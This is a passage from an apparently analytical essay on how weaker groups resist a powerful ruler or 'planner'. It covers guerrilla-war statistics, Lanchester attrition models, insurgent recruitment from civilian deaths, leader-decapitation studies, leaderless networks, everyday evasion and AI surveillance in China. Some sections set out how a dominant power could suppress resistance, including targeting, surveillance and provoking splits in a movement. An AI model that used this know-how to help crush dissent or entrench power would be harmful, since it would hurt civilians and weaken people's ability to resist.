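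The ruler can read the constitution too. If citizens have agreed to resist any tax above 20%, a clever ruler will charge 20% and look for something the agreement doesn't mention. A vaguer rule would be harder to get around, but the citizens might disagree about whether the ruler had broken it. The ruler would then need to persuade only one group that nothing was wrong.

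## Guerrilla war: hiding and choosing where to fight

The citizens in Cason and Mui's experiments could only resist the ruler or give in. Guerrillas can also hide and wait to fight until they find a place where the ruler has few forces.

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied two centuries of wars in which one side was much stronger than the other. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title gives the results by period:

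| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

These figures depend on how Arreguín-Toft defined strength and victory. He measured a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and counted a side as stronger only if it had at least ten times its opponent's power. A country with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent therefore qualifies, though many gaps were far larger.

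Stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the stronger side. That is reasonable for guerrillas, who often need only to avoid losing. But the wars still going on when the data ended all fall in the last period, so the rule raises that period's figure in particular.

The list also includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it leaves out revolts that the police crushed quickly and revolts that nobody dared to start. The percentages therefore don't show how likely a weak group is to succeed when it first considers resisting.

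### Whether strategy explains the victories

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weaker side does well when one side uses a direct strategy and the other an indirect one. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one aims to break its will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, inflicting losses while avoiding pitched battles. The stronger side's indirect strategy is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians.

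If both sides fight directly, or both indirectly, the stronger side can use its full advantage and should win quickly. If one fights directly and the other indirectly, the war should drag on, which favours the weaker side. The stronger side did win 76% of the wars with matched strategies, while the weaker side won 63% of those with opposed strategies. Matched wars lasted 2.7 years on average and opposed wars 4.9. Outside support doesn't explain the difference in win rates, because weaker sides without it were still three times as likely to win an opposed war as a matched one.

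But *How the Weak Win Wars* counts only 22 opposed wars and 151 matched ones, according to Adrien Schu's review of the book. The weaker side won about 35 of the matched wars and 14 of the opposed ones, so most of its victories came in wars it should have lost according to the theory.

Opposed strategies can't explain much of the trend either. The share of wars with opposed strategies rose from 6% in the first period to 22% in the last. If the weaker side had always won 23% of matched wars and 64% of opposed ones, that increase would have raised its overall success rate from about 26% to 32%. The actual rate rose from 12% to 51%. Schu points out that the weaker side's success rate in matched wars alone rose from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something else must have changed.

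Classifying the wars also took judgement. When the strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the last phase. The Boer War of 1899–1902 counts as matched because it ended with the British using concentration camps against Boer guerrillas. The two sides also didn't choose their strategies at random. People with mountains to hide in are more likely to become guerrillas, and the mountains might help them whatever strategy they choose.

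### How much each side has at stake

Andrew Mack gave an earlier explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). A major power fighting a small country isn't fighting for its own survival, so the war competes with its other goals for money and attention. The small country will put up with much more hardship. If the major power doesn't win quickly, its public or rival politicians may force it to stop.

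Arreguín-Toft objects that strong countries often treat small wars as vital. Britain fought the Boers partly because it believed that the safety of India depended on controlling the Cape, and the United States came to see South Vietnam as a test of its credibility. He agrees that the stronger side may lose the will to fight, but thinks this happens only when victory takes longer than expected.

The book's two modern case studies fit Mack's explanation at least as well. By Arreguín-Toft's own account, the United States had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969 but still withdrew in 1973 because public opinion had turned against the war. In Afghanistan, the Soviet army turned to barbarism and badly hurt many guerrilla groups. That made the two sides' strategies match, so under his theory the Soviets should have won, but they left without winning. Schu concludes that each side's willingness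 to continue decided the Vietnam War.

Guerrillas who depend on the enemy losing patience would have little hope against a planner that answers to no voters or is fighting for its own survival.

Guerrillas have also benefited from their enemies' bad habits. In *Why the weak win wars*, Hartigan (2009) asked why strong armies keep using strategies that don't give them the best chance of winning. He found that, apart from the chance of victory, an army's institutional preferences had the most influence on its choice of strategy, and that the US military favoured direct attack too heavily. A planner would presumably change its methods sooner than these armies did.

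Even a planner might not find a method that is both quick and lasting. In Vietnam, US Marines had some success by working with village militias and slowly widening the area they patrolled, but this could only work over a long time. In 1957 the French army used torture to defeat insurgents in Algiers. When the public found out, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, which became independent in 1962.

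### Why a hidden force can beat a larger one

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how two forces wear each other down, which Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews. Suppose *x* guerrillas fight *y* soldiers in the open, where everyone can see and aim at the enemy. Each side then loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting:

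d*x*/d*t* = −*cy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

Here *a* is the rate at which one guerrilla hits soldiers, and *c* is the rate at which one soldier hits guerrillas. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *ax*² − *cy*² stays the same throughout the fight, so the guerrillas win if *ax*² is larger than *cy*² at the start. This result, Lanchester's square law, means that doubling a side's hit rate doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers makes it four times as strong.

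Under the square law, a small force that fights all its enemies at once loses badly. If 100 guerrillas meet 1,000 equally skilled soldiers in the open, the guerrillas all die and kill only about five soldiers. But if the soldiers are spread over 20 posts of 50, the guerrillas can attack one post with their whole force, destroy it, and lose about 13 people. They can destroy three posts this way, killing 150 soldiers, and still have 50 fighters left. They don't need to hide or shoot any better to do this, but they do have to get away from each post before help arrives.

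S. J. Deitchman added hiding to the equations in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). Guerrillas waiting in ambush can see the soldiers and aim at them. The soldiers can't see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. The number of hits they make now depends on how many guerrillas are there to hit, as well as on how many soldiers are shooting:

d*y*/d*t* = −*ax* and d*x*/d*t* = −*bxy*

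Dividing the second equation by the first gives d*x*/d*y* = (*b*/*a*)*y*. If the fight starts with *x*₀ guerrillas and *y*₀ soldiers, integrating gives

*a*(*x*₀ − *x*) = (*b*/2)(*y*₀² − *y*²)

The guerrillas win if some of them are left when *y* reaches zero, which requires

*x*₀ > (*b*/2*a*) × *y*₀²

Suppose 200 soldiers walk into an ambush. Each guerrilla hits a soldier once every ten minutes on average, so *a* is 0.1 per minute. Each soldier fires ten shots a minute at random into 10,000 square metres of hillside, where each guerrilla exposes half a square metre, so *b* is 10 × 0.5/10,000, or 0.0005. The guerrillas win if they have more than 100 fighters. If the soldiers could see the guerrillas and aim equally well, the guerrillas would need more than 200.

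If the guerrillas spread out over twice the area, *b* halves, so just over 50 of them would be enough. But hiding helps less against a larger force. On the original hillside, the guerrillas would need 400 fighters to match 400 soldiers, as many as in the open, because so many shots would land among them. Guerrillas therefore do best when they attack small groups.

Surprise also wears off. *Lanchester Models for Phase II Insurgency* (Schaffer, 1965) treats the early part of an ambush separately because the attackers' effectiveness changes quickly during it. Once the soldiers have taken cover and worked out where the shots are coming from, the guerrillas may do better to leave. Luck matters too, especially in small fights. *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (Kisi and Hirose, 1966) adds chance to Deitchman's model, so that it gives the probability of winning instead of a certain winner.

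The right terrain can help even a force that isn't hidden. Kress describes defenders at the end of a narrow mountain pass, where all of them can shoot but only the attacker at the front can shoot back. If everyone shoots equally well, 20 defenders can match 200 attackers.

### Why attacking guerrillas can create more of them

Soldiers can usually find some of the guerrillas but not all. Kress gives a formula for these intermediate cases. If each side's fighters are equally effective at the start of the fight, matching 100 guerrillas takes this many soldiers:

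| Guerrillas the soldiers can see | Soldiers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 141 |
| 10% | 129 |
| 50% | 111 |
| 80% | 104 |
| All | 100 |

These figures understate the benefit of hiding, because soldiers who can't see their targets are usually less effective from the start. They also leave out the further advantage guerrillas gain by hiding among civilians.

Kress and Roberto Szechtman built a model that includes them. In the model, some of the army's attacks rely on good information and hit guerrillas. The rest hit people at random, nearly all of them civilians, and the anger this causes brings the guerrillas new recruits.

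Suppose that of every ten people the army kills, three are correctly identified guerrillas and the other seven are hit at random, so nearly all of those seven are civilians. If every two civilian deaths produce one recruit, the guerrillas lose about three fighters and gain about three and a half. A larger army doesn't solve this problem, because it kills guerrillas faster but also creates recruits faster. In this example, the guerrillas' numbers would settle at about 5% of the population, where the random attacks kill enough of them for total losses to match recruitment.

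More generally, if each civilian death produces *r* recruits, the army can wipe out a small insurgency only if the share of its attacks that rely on good information is more than

*r*/(1 + *r*)

This is a third if two deaths produce one recruit, and half if every death produces one. In a more realistic version of the model, information becomes scarcer as the number of guerrillas falls. The army can then keep the insurgency small but can never eliminate it by force. Real insurgencies can also end through amnesties or political reforms, which the model leaves out.

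The need for information may help explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. In 2009 the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that armies with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles have less contact with local people and so learn less from them. But their finding is a correlation, and armies with many vehicles may have fought in harder wars.

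An officer's account in War on the Rocks describes how information helped in Afghanistan. On the officer's first deployment, the unit "worked hard but aimlessly", and civilians could report something only by walking up to the base's gate in daylight. On the second, the unit concentrated on gathering information, received tips, and captured the insurgents' financiers and forgers. This is one person's experience, and other things may have changed between deployments.

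### What guerrillas plan and what they leave to chance

Little of what guerrillas do is random. The Chinese revolutionary Mao Zedong advised them to "avoid the solid, attack the hollow", which means choosing targets carefully. Unlike the weaker commander in the Colonel Blotto game, guerrillas watching a road can see how strong a convoy is before deciding whether to attack. This leakage of information favours the weaker side and reduces its need to randomize.

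North Vietnam's leaders also planned their response to defeat. They studied the large battles they had lost early on and concluded that American firepower would destroy their main units in almost any open fight. Their soldiers began moving in so close that the Americans couldn't use artillery or aircraft without hitting their own troops, and North Vietnam shifted more resources to guerrilla war.

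Hiding and randomness protect guerrillas in different ways. A single informer can reveal a hidden camp, but not the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. A planner may even find the camp by working out where it would put one itself. It can also anticipate ambushes if the guerrillas always use the best bend in the road, so they may do better to pick at random among several good places.

In one well-known case, the stronger side was the unpredictable one. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery in Chechnya often shelled villages without a pattern. Lyall compared shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and found that the shelling reduced later insurgent attacks by 24%. Because the shells fell without regard to where the insurgents were active, this comparison is fairer than most wartime comparisons.

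At least in the short term, the result goes against Kress and Szechtman's assumption that harming civilians strengthens an insurgency. But it doesn't show that unpredictability reduced the attacks, since Lyall had no predictably shelled villages to use as a comparison. The shells may have killed fighters, destroyed supplies, or frightened villagers into sending the insurgents away. Shelling villages indiscriminately is also a war crime.

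### Whether drones and AI make hiding harder

Armies were removing guerrillas' hiding places long before they had aircraft. From 1830, the Russian empire fought the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus Mountains, who attacked its columns and then vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, Arreguín-Toft writes. By 1859 they could bring up heavy artillery to destroy the mountain forts, and resistance soon collapsed.

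Drones can make open country dangerous. In Ukraine, they have made it hard for either army to move vehicles near the front unseen. But a camera can't show whether a person in a market is a guerrilla. AI can help by combining images with other information, such as phone records, but even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes when few of the people it checks are guerrillas.

Suppose a system checks a million people and correctly flags 90% of the guerrillas among them:

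| Guerrillas in the population | Civilians wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8% |

If two civilian deaths produce one recruit, an army that attacked everyone the system flagged would make the insurgency grow in the first case and shrink in the second. But as the insurgency shrank, the army would move towards the third case, where attacks create more guerrillas than they kill. A planner could avoid this by investigating people before attacking them, or by arresting them instead.

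Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, estimate how much better targeting could reduce civilian deaths, using the war in Gaza as their example. In their model, a fraction β of attacks hits militants accurately, and the rest hit the population at random. If militants are a small share *m* of the population, then by the time the army has killed them all, the share of civilians killed is about

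*m* × (1 − β)/β

Kress and MacKay estimate that militants make up at most about 2% of Gaza's population and that β, the share of attacks that are accurate, is about a third. At those values, about 4% of civilians would die, or two for every militant. If β were only a tenth, nine civilians would die for every militant. Starting from a third, redirecting 1% of all attacks from random to accurate would reduce civilian deaths by about 4.5%. Kress and MacKay based their estimate of β on casualty figures they call highly uncertain, and they say the true value may be lower. The model also doesn't show whether more drones or better software would raise β in practice.

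The weaker side can use drones too. According to an essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, cheap autonomous systems let weak groups keep harassing a stronger enemy. A group that attacks shipping, as the Houthis have done in the Red Sea, doesn't need to sink many ships, because the risk alone raises insurance costs and makes companies choose longer routes. The stronger side also has to keep patrolling.

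However, the essay also notes that losing a drone does a government much less political harm than losing a soldier. If Mack is right that guerrillas win by making a war too damaging to continue, replacing soldiers with drones may hurt them more than better surveillance does. They could hide for years and still have no way to make a planner stop fighting, because it would have few soldiers for them to kill.

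## What leaderless groups gain and lose

Losing one person can ruin a guerrilla army, however well it hides. In 1992 Peruvian police arrested Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Maoist Shining Path insurgency, and the group never regained its strength. A group with no single leader and no indispensable member gives a planner no such target. How much this protects the group depends on how its members communicate and what they are trying to achieve.

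### Networks without a centre

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research organization RAND, looked for a way to keep several hundred communication stations in touch after a nuclear attack. If the stations all connect through a central one, a single bomb can cut them off from one another. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) proposed linking each station to its neighbours instead, like the knots in a fishing net. Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, counting a station as surviving only if it was undamaged and could still reach the largest group of connected stations.

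A network needs about one link per station to hold together. With three or four times that many, nearly all the undamaged stations could still reach each other, even after very heavy attacks. Cutting such a network in two takes many weapons. In one of Baran's examples, an attacker has to break all 32 links that cross the dividing line. If each weapon works half the time, the attacker needs nine per link, or 288 in all, for a better than 90% chance of success.

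The extra links help only if messages can get around the damage. Suppose each pair of stations has three fixed routes, each passing through ten other stations, and an attack destroys a fifth of all stations. A given route then survives about 11% of the time, and at least one of the three survives only 29% of the time. In Baran's design, each station instead used recent traffic to work out the best direction for each message. No central station gave orders, but every station had to follow the same rules and use the same message format, which somebody had to set in advance.

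Many networks that grow without a design have hubs, because newcomers tend to link to whoever already has many links. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared a model network of this kind with one whose links were spread evenly. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs did not lengthen the average path between the rest, since most nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. These are the points at which networks broke into small pieces when the best-connected nodes went first:

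| Network | Share of nodes removed |
|---|---|
| Model with evenly spread links | 28% |
| Model with hubs | 18% |
| Sample of 325,729 web pages | 6.7% |
| Internet, mapped as 6,209 connected networks | 3% |

An underground movement may grow hubs in the same way if new members keep joining through a few popular organizers. It would then survive random arrests but not a planner that worked out whom to arrest.

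Counting links turned out to be a poor way to find the members a group can't do without. Albert and Barabási noted in their own review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, that the earlier results cover only who is connected to whom. In a power grid, the load from a failed line shifts to other lines, which may then fail too, so a small attack can do more damage than the map of connections suggests. An attack can also do less damage than the map suggests. In 2005 the engineer John Doyle and colleagues showed that the Internet's best-connected routers mostly sit at its edges, where they serve many customers. Destroying them would cut off those customers without breaking up the core. In 2019 Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 real networks and found that only 4% showed strong evidence of the pattern Albert and colleagues had modelled.

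### When armed groups lose their leaders

Governments have killed or captured hundreds of militant leaders, but researchers disagree about what this achieves. The political scientist Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases from 1945 to 2004. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, which happened only 17% of the time. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports success rates of 54% for groups with fewer than 25 members and 9% for those with more than 10,000. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that, overall, 53% of the groups that lost a leader eventually collapsed, compared with 70% of those that didn't.

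That comparison doesn't show that losing a leader helps a group survive. Governments probably try hardest to kill the leaders of groups that are difficult to destroy, and a group that lasts for decades has more time to lose a leader.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price took account of how long groups had existed and reached the opposite conclusion. Among 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, those that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that hadn't. The effect was largest in a group's first year, halved after about ten, and may have disappeared after twenty years. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, so most would have counted as failures under Jordan's rule.

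Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) addressed the problem of comparing unlike groups by comparing successful attempts on leaders with near misses, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916 American agents poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, and he reportedly drank half the cup and felt only slightly ill. Johnston found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. With so few cases, either figure could be off by about 15 points.

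Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible. She also notes that Johnston's data stop before many killings of leaders that failed to destroy their groups. But Johnston's comparison is the fairest of the three, and it suggests that leaders often matter a great deal.

Even if killing leaders helps end wars, attacks may increase in the meantime. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) also compared hits with misses, in this case American drone strikes that killed terrorist leaders in Pakistan and strikes that missed them. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%.

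It remains unclear whether groups without a leader last longer. Price found no significant effect of a group's structure, but structure is hard to classify from outside. Johnston doubts that decentralized groups are tougher, because small cells with little contact struggle to organize large attacks. Jordan replies that groups forced to decentralize may be weaker, but her case studies suggest that those already decentralized cope better. Al-Qaeda is not the example it once seemed to be, because, as Price notes, papers found when American forces raided Osama bin Laden's house in 2011 showed that he was still very much in charge.

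Some groups survive because they are well organized. In a 2019 book covering more than 1,000 removals of leaders from 180 groups, Jordan credits survival to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Discussing the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues (2021) describe how al-Qaeda in Iraq replaced its founder with a little-known administrator after an American strike killed him in 2006. The group also set rules for choosing later leaders, so that authority came from the office and not the person. Its successor, the Islamic State, went further in 2019 and appointed a leader without revealing who he was.

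Hamas has also replaced many leaders. WTOP's *Israel has killed 2 Hamas military leaders this month* (2026) reports that Israel killed the head of its military wing and then his replacement within two weeks. An analyst quoted in the article doubted that such killings alone would make the group disarm. A succession rule protects a group much as Baran's spare links protect a network, but someone has to make the rule and the other members have to accept it.

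### What secrecy and division cost

Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist, argued in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that secret groups have to trade safety against control. Leaders need reports and receipts to check that members choose useful targets and spend money honestly, but every message can lead the police to both the sender and the reader. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, wrote to a cell in Yemen to ask why it had bought a new fax machine for $470 and what had happened to the two old ones. An American journalist later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul.

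A group that gives up control is harmed less when its messages are captured, but it can't make its members do what is good for the group. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024), which draws on letters from bin Laden's house, finds that leaders can work out how to avoid drones, but members in the field resist the precautions. Decentralized groups find it hardest to enforce precautions, and this hurts them more as their opponent's surveillance improves.

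Members may also choose targets that turn the public against the group. *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) finds that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa without central leadership were more likely to attack civilians. Groups in Pakistan and Afghanistan also became much less selective in choosing targets after drone strikes weakened their leadership. A planner that wanted an excuse for a crackdown could provoke a few angry members, and nobody in the group could hold them back.

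Whole movements face a similar problem when rival groups share a cause. In a 2011 book on the Palestinian national movement, Wendy Pearlman argued that nonviolent protest requires cohesion, because people have to turn out together and stay restrained, while a divided movement turns violent more easily. Peter Krause's *Rebel Power* (2017) compares the Palestinian, Zionist, Algerian and Irish movements and finds that they did best when one group dominated. A dominant group expects to govern after victory, so it concentrates on winning. Its weaker rivals may gain more by outbidding it or spoiling its deals.

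Causation could run the other way, since people may join whichever group is already winning. But Krause's account fits Price's finding that terrorist groups with rivals were 39% less likely to end than those without. Competition may help individual groups survive while damaging their shared cause.

A planner can make such divisions worse. In 1969 the FBI sent an anonymous letter to the leader of a Chicago street gang, falsely warning him that the Black Panthers, a Black revolutionary party, had "a hit out" for him. The Panthers had leaders who could deny it, but a leaderless movement has nobody who can speak for the rest or stop members from taking the kind of bribes that Dal Bó described.

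Having no leader also makes it hard to bargain. France's yellow vest movement began in 2018 as a protest against a fuel tax and had no agreed leaders. When some members planned to meet the prime minister, they received death threats from others and pulled out. The government dropped the tax anyway. A movement like this can win when its opponent can give way without a deal, but it can't promise to stop in exchange for something more.

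### Resistance without a plan

The best case for acting without any plan comes from people who never form a movement. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village from 1978 to 1980. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he reports that poor villagers worked slowly, stole a little grain, pretended not to understand, and appeared to obey orders they ignored. They almost never confronted the rich or the state openly.

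Farmers' response to an Islamic tithe on rice is typical. They registered less land than they farmed, understated their harvests, and handed over damp or dirty grain. They paid only a small part of what they owed. Nobody organized this, so the authorities had no leader to arrest and no meeting to infiltrate.

Such resistance works without trust because each person benefits from their own act. A farmer who hides a sack of rice keeps the rice, whereas someone who joins a revolt takes a risk for everybody's benefit and may do better by staying home, whatever the others do. Resistance of this kind therefore avoids the main weakness of the voters and customers whom a planner could buy cheaply, which was that each of them gained by giving in.

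The authorities can't easily stop this kind of evasion because each offence is so small. Suppose a million households each hide $3 worth of grain, and searching a house costs $5. Searching them all would cost $5 million and recover $3 million. The state could instead search one house in a hundred at random and fine offenders more than $300, so that the average penalty for hiding grain exceeds the $3 gained. But local officials may not want to impose such a fine on their neighbours, and many poor households couldn't pay it.

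Small acts can add up to a large effect. Scott cites an estimate that nearly 250,000 white men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War, which helped bring about the Confederacy's defeat. Benedict Kerkvliet's *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005) argues that Vietnamese farmers did much to end collective farming. They worked carelessly on the collective's fields while tending their own plots well, and output suffered. In the 1980s the Communist government gave farming back to households, though there had been no organized opposition.

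In both cases, the authorities needed people's work. Malaysian landowners needed less of it once they began to hire combine harvesters, and the poor lost much of their income from cutting rice. Some women hinted that they would refuse to transplant seedlings for farmers who used the machines. The farmers threatened to bring in workers from elsewhere, and the boycott collapsed. Foot-dragging had no effect on a machine, and the villagers couldn't keep up the united action needed to stop its use.

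Evasion can also fail against a state willing to do enough harm. During China's famine of 1959–61, villagers hid grain, officials searched for it and took what they found, and tens of millions of people died. Scott warned against romanticizing these methods, which he thought would usually reduce exploitation only a little. Evasion can wear down a policy over years, but it can't replace the policy or stop something that will happen next week.

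### How AI surveillance changes the odds

Everyday resistance depends on how much it costs to watch people. In the hidden grain example, if software could check a household for 10 cents, checking all one million households would cost $100,000 and recover $3 million. Employers already do something similar. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity to look busy, which is a modern form of false compliance.

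Most of the research concerns open protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with government purchasing records and found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, which affects protest independently of anything the police do. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

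This is fairly strong evidence that AI surveillance discourages people from gathering in public. It doesn't show that they became more content or obedient, and the counts come from news reports, which miss many small protests. A later paper by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import such technology from China in years of domestic unrest.

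Surveillance can also lead a government to provide less to the public. The political scientist Xu Xu found in 2021 that Chinese local governments with a digital surveillance programme arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. A ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has a reason to keep everyone fairly satisfied. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the ruler may find it cheaper to target them than to satisfy everyone, so people get less protection from being in a crowd.

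Large protests without national leaders broke out in many Chinese cities in November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a city under strict Covid controls. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data and cameras to trace people who had taken part, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, so it's not clear how much the protests contributed to that decision. They show that surveillance can fail to prevent a protest when many people are angry about the same thing at once, though it can still help police punish protesters afterwards.

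False compliance may also make the software less accurate. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear punishment hide what they think, which leaves AI with less honest data to learn from. Yang tested this on AI used for censorship in China and found that it was less accurate where there had been more repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they thought. Adding more data of the same kind helped little, but adding data from freer countries did help.
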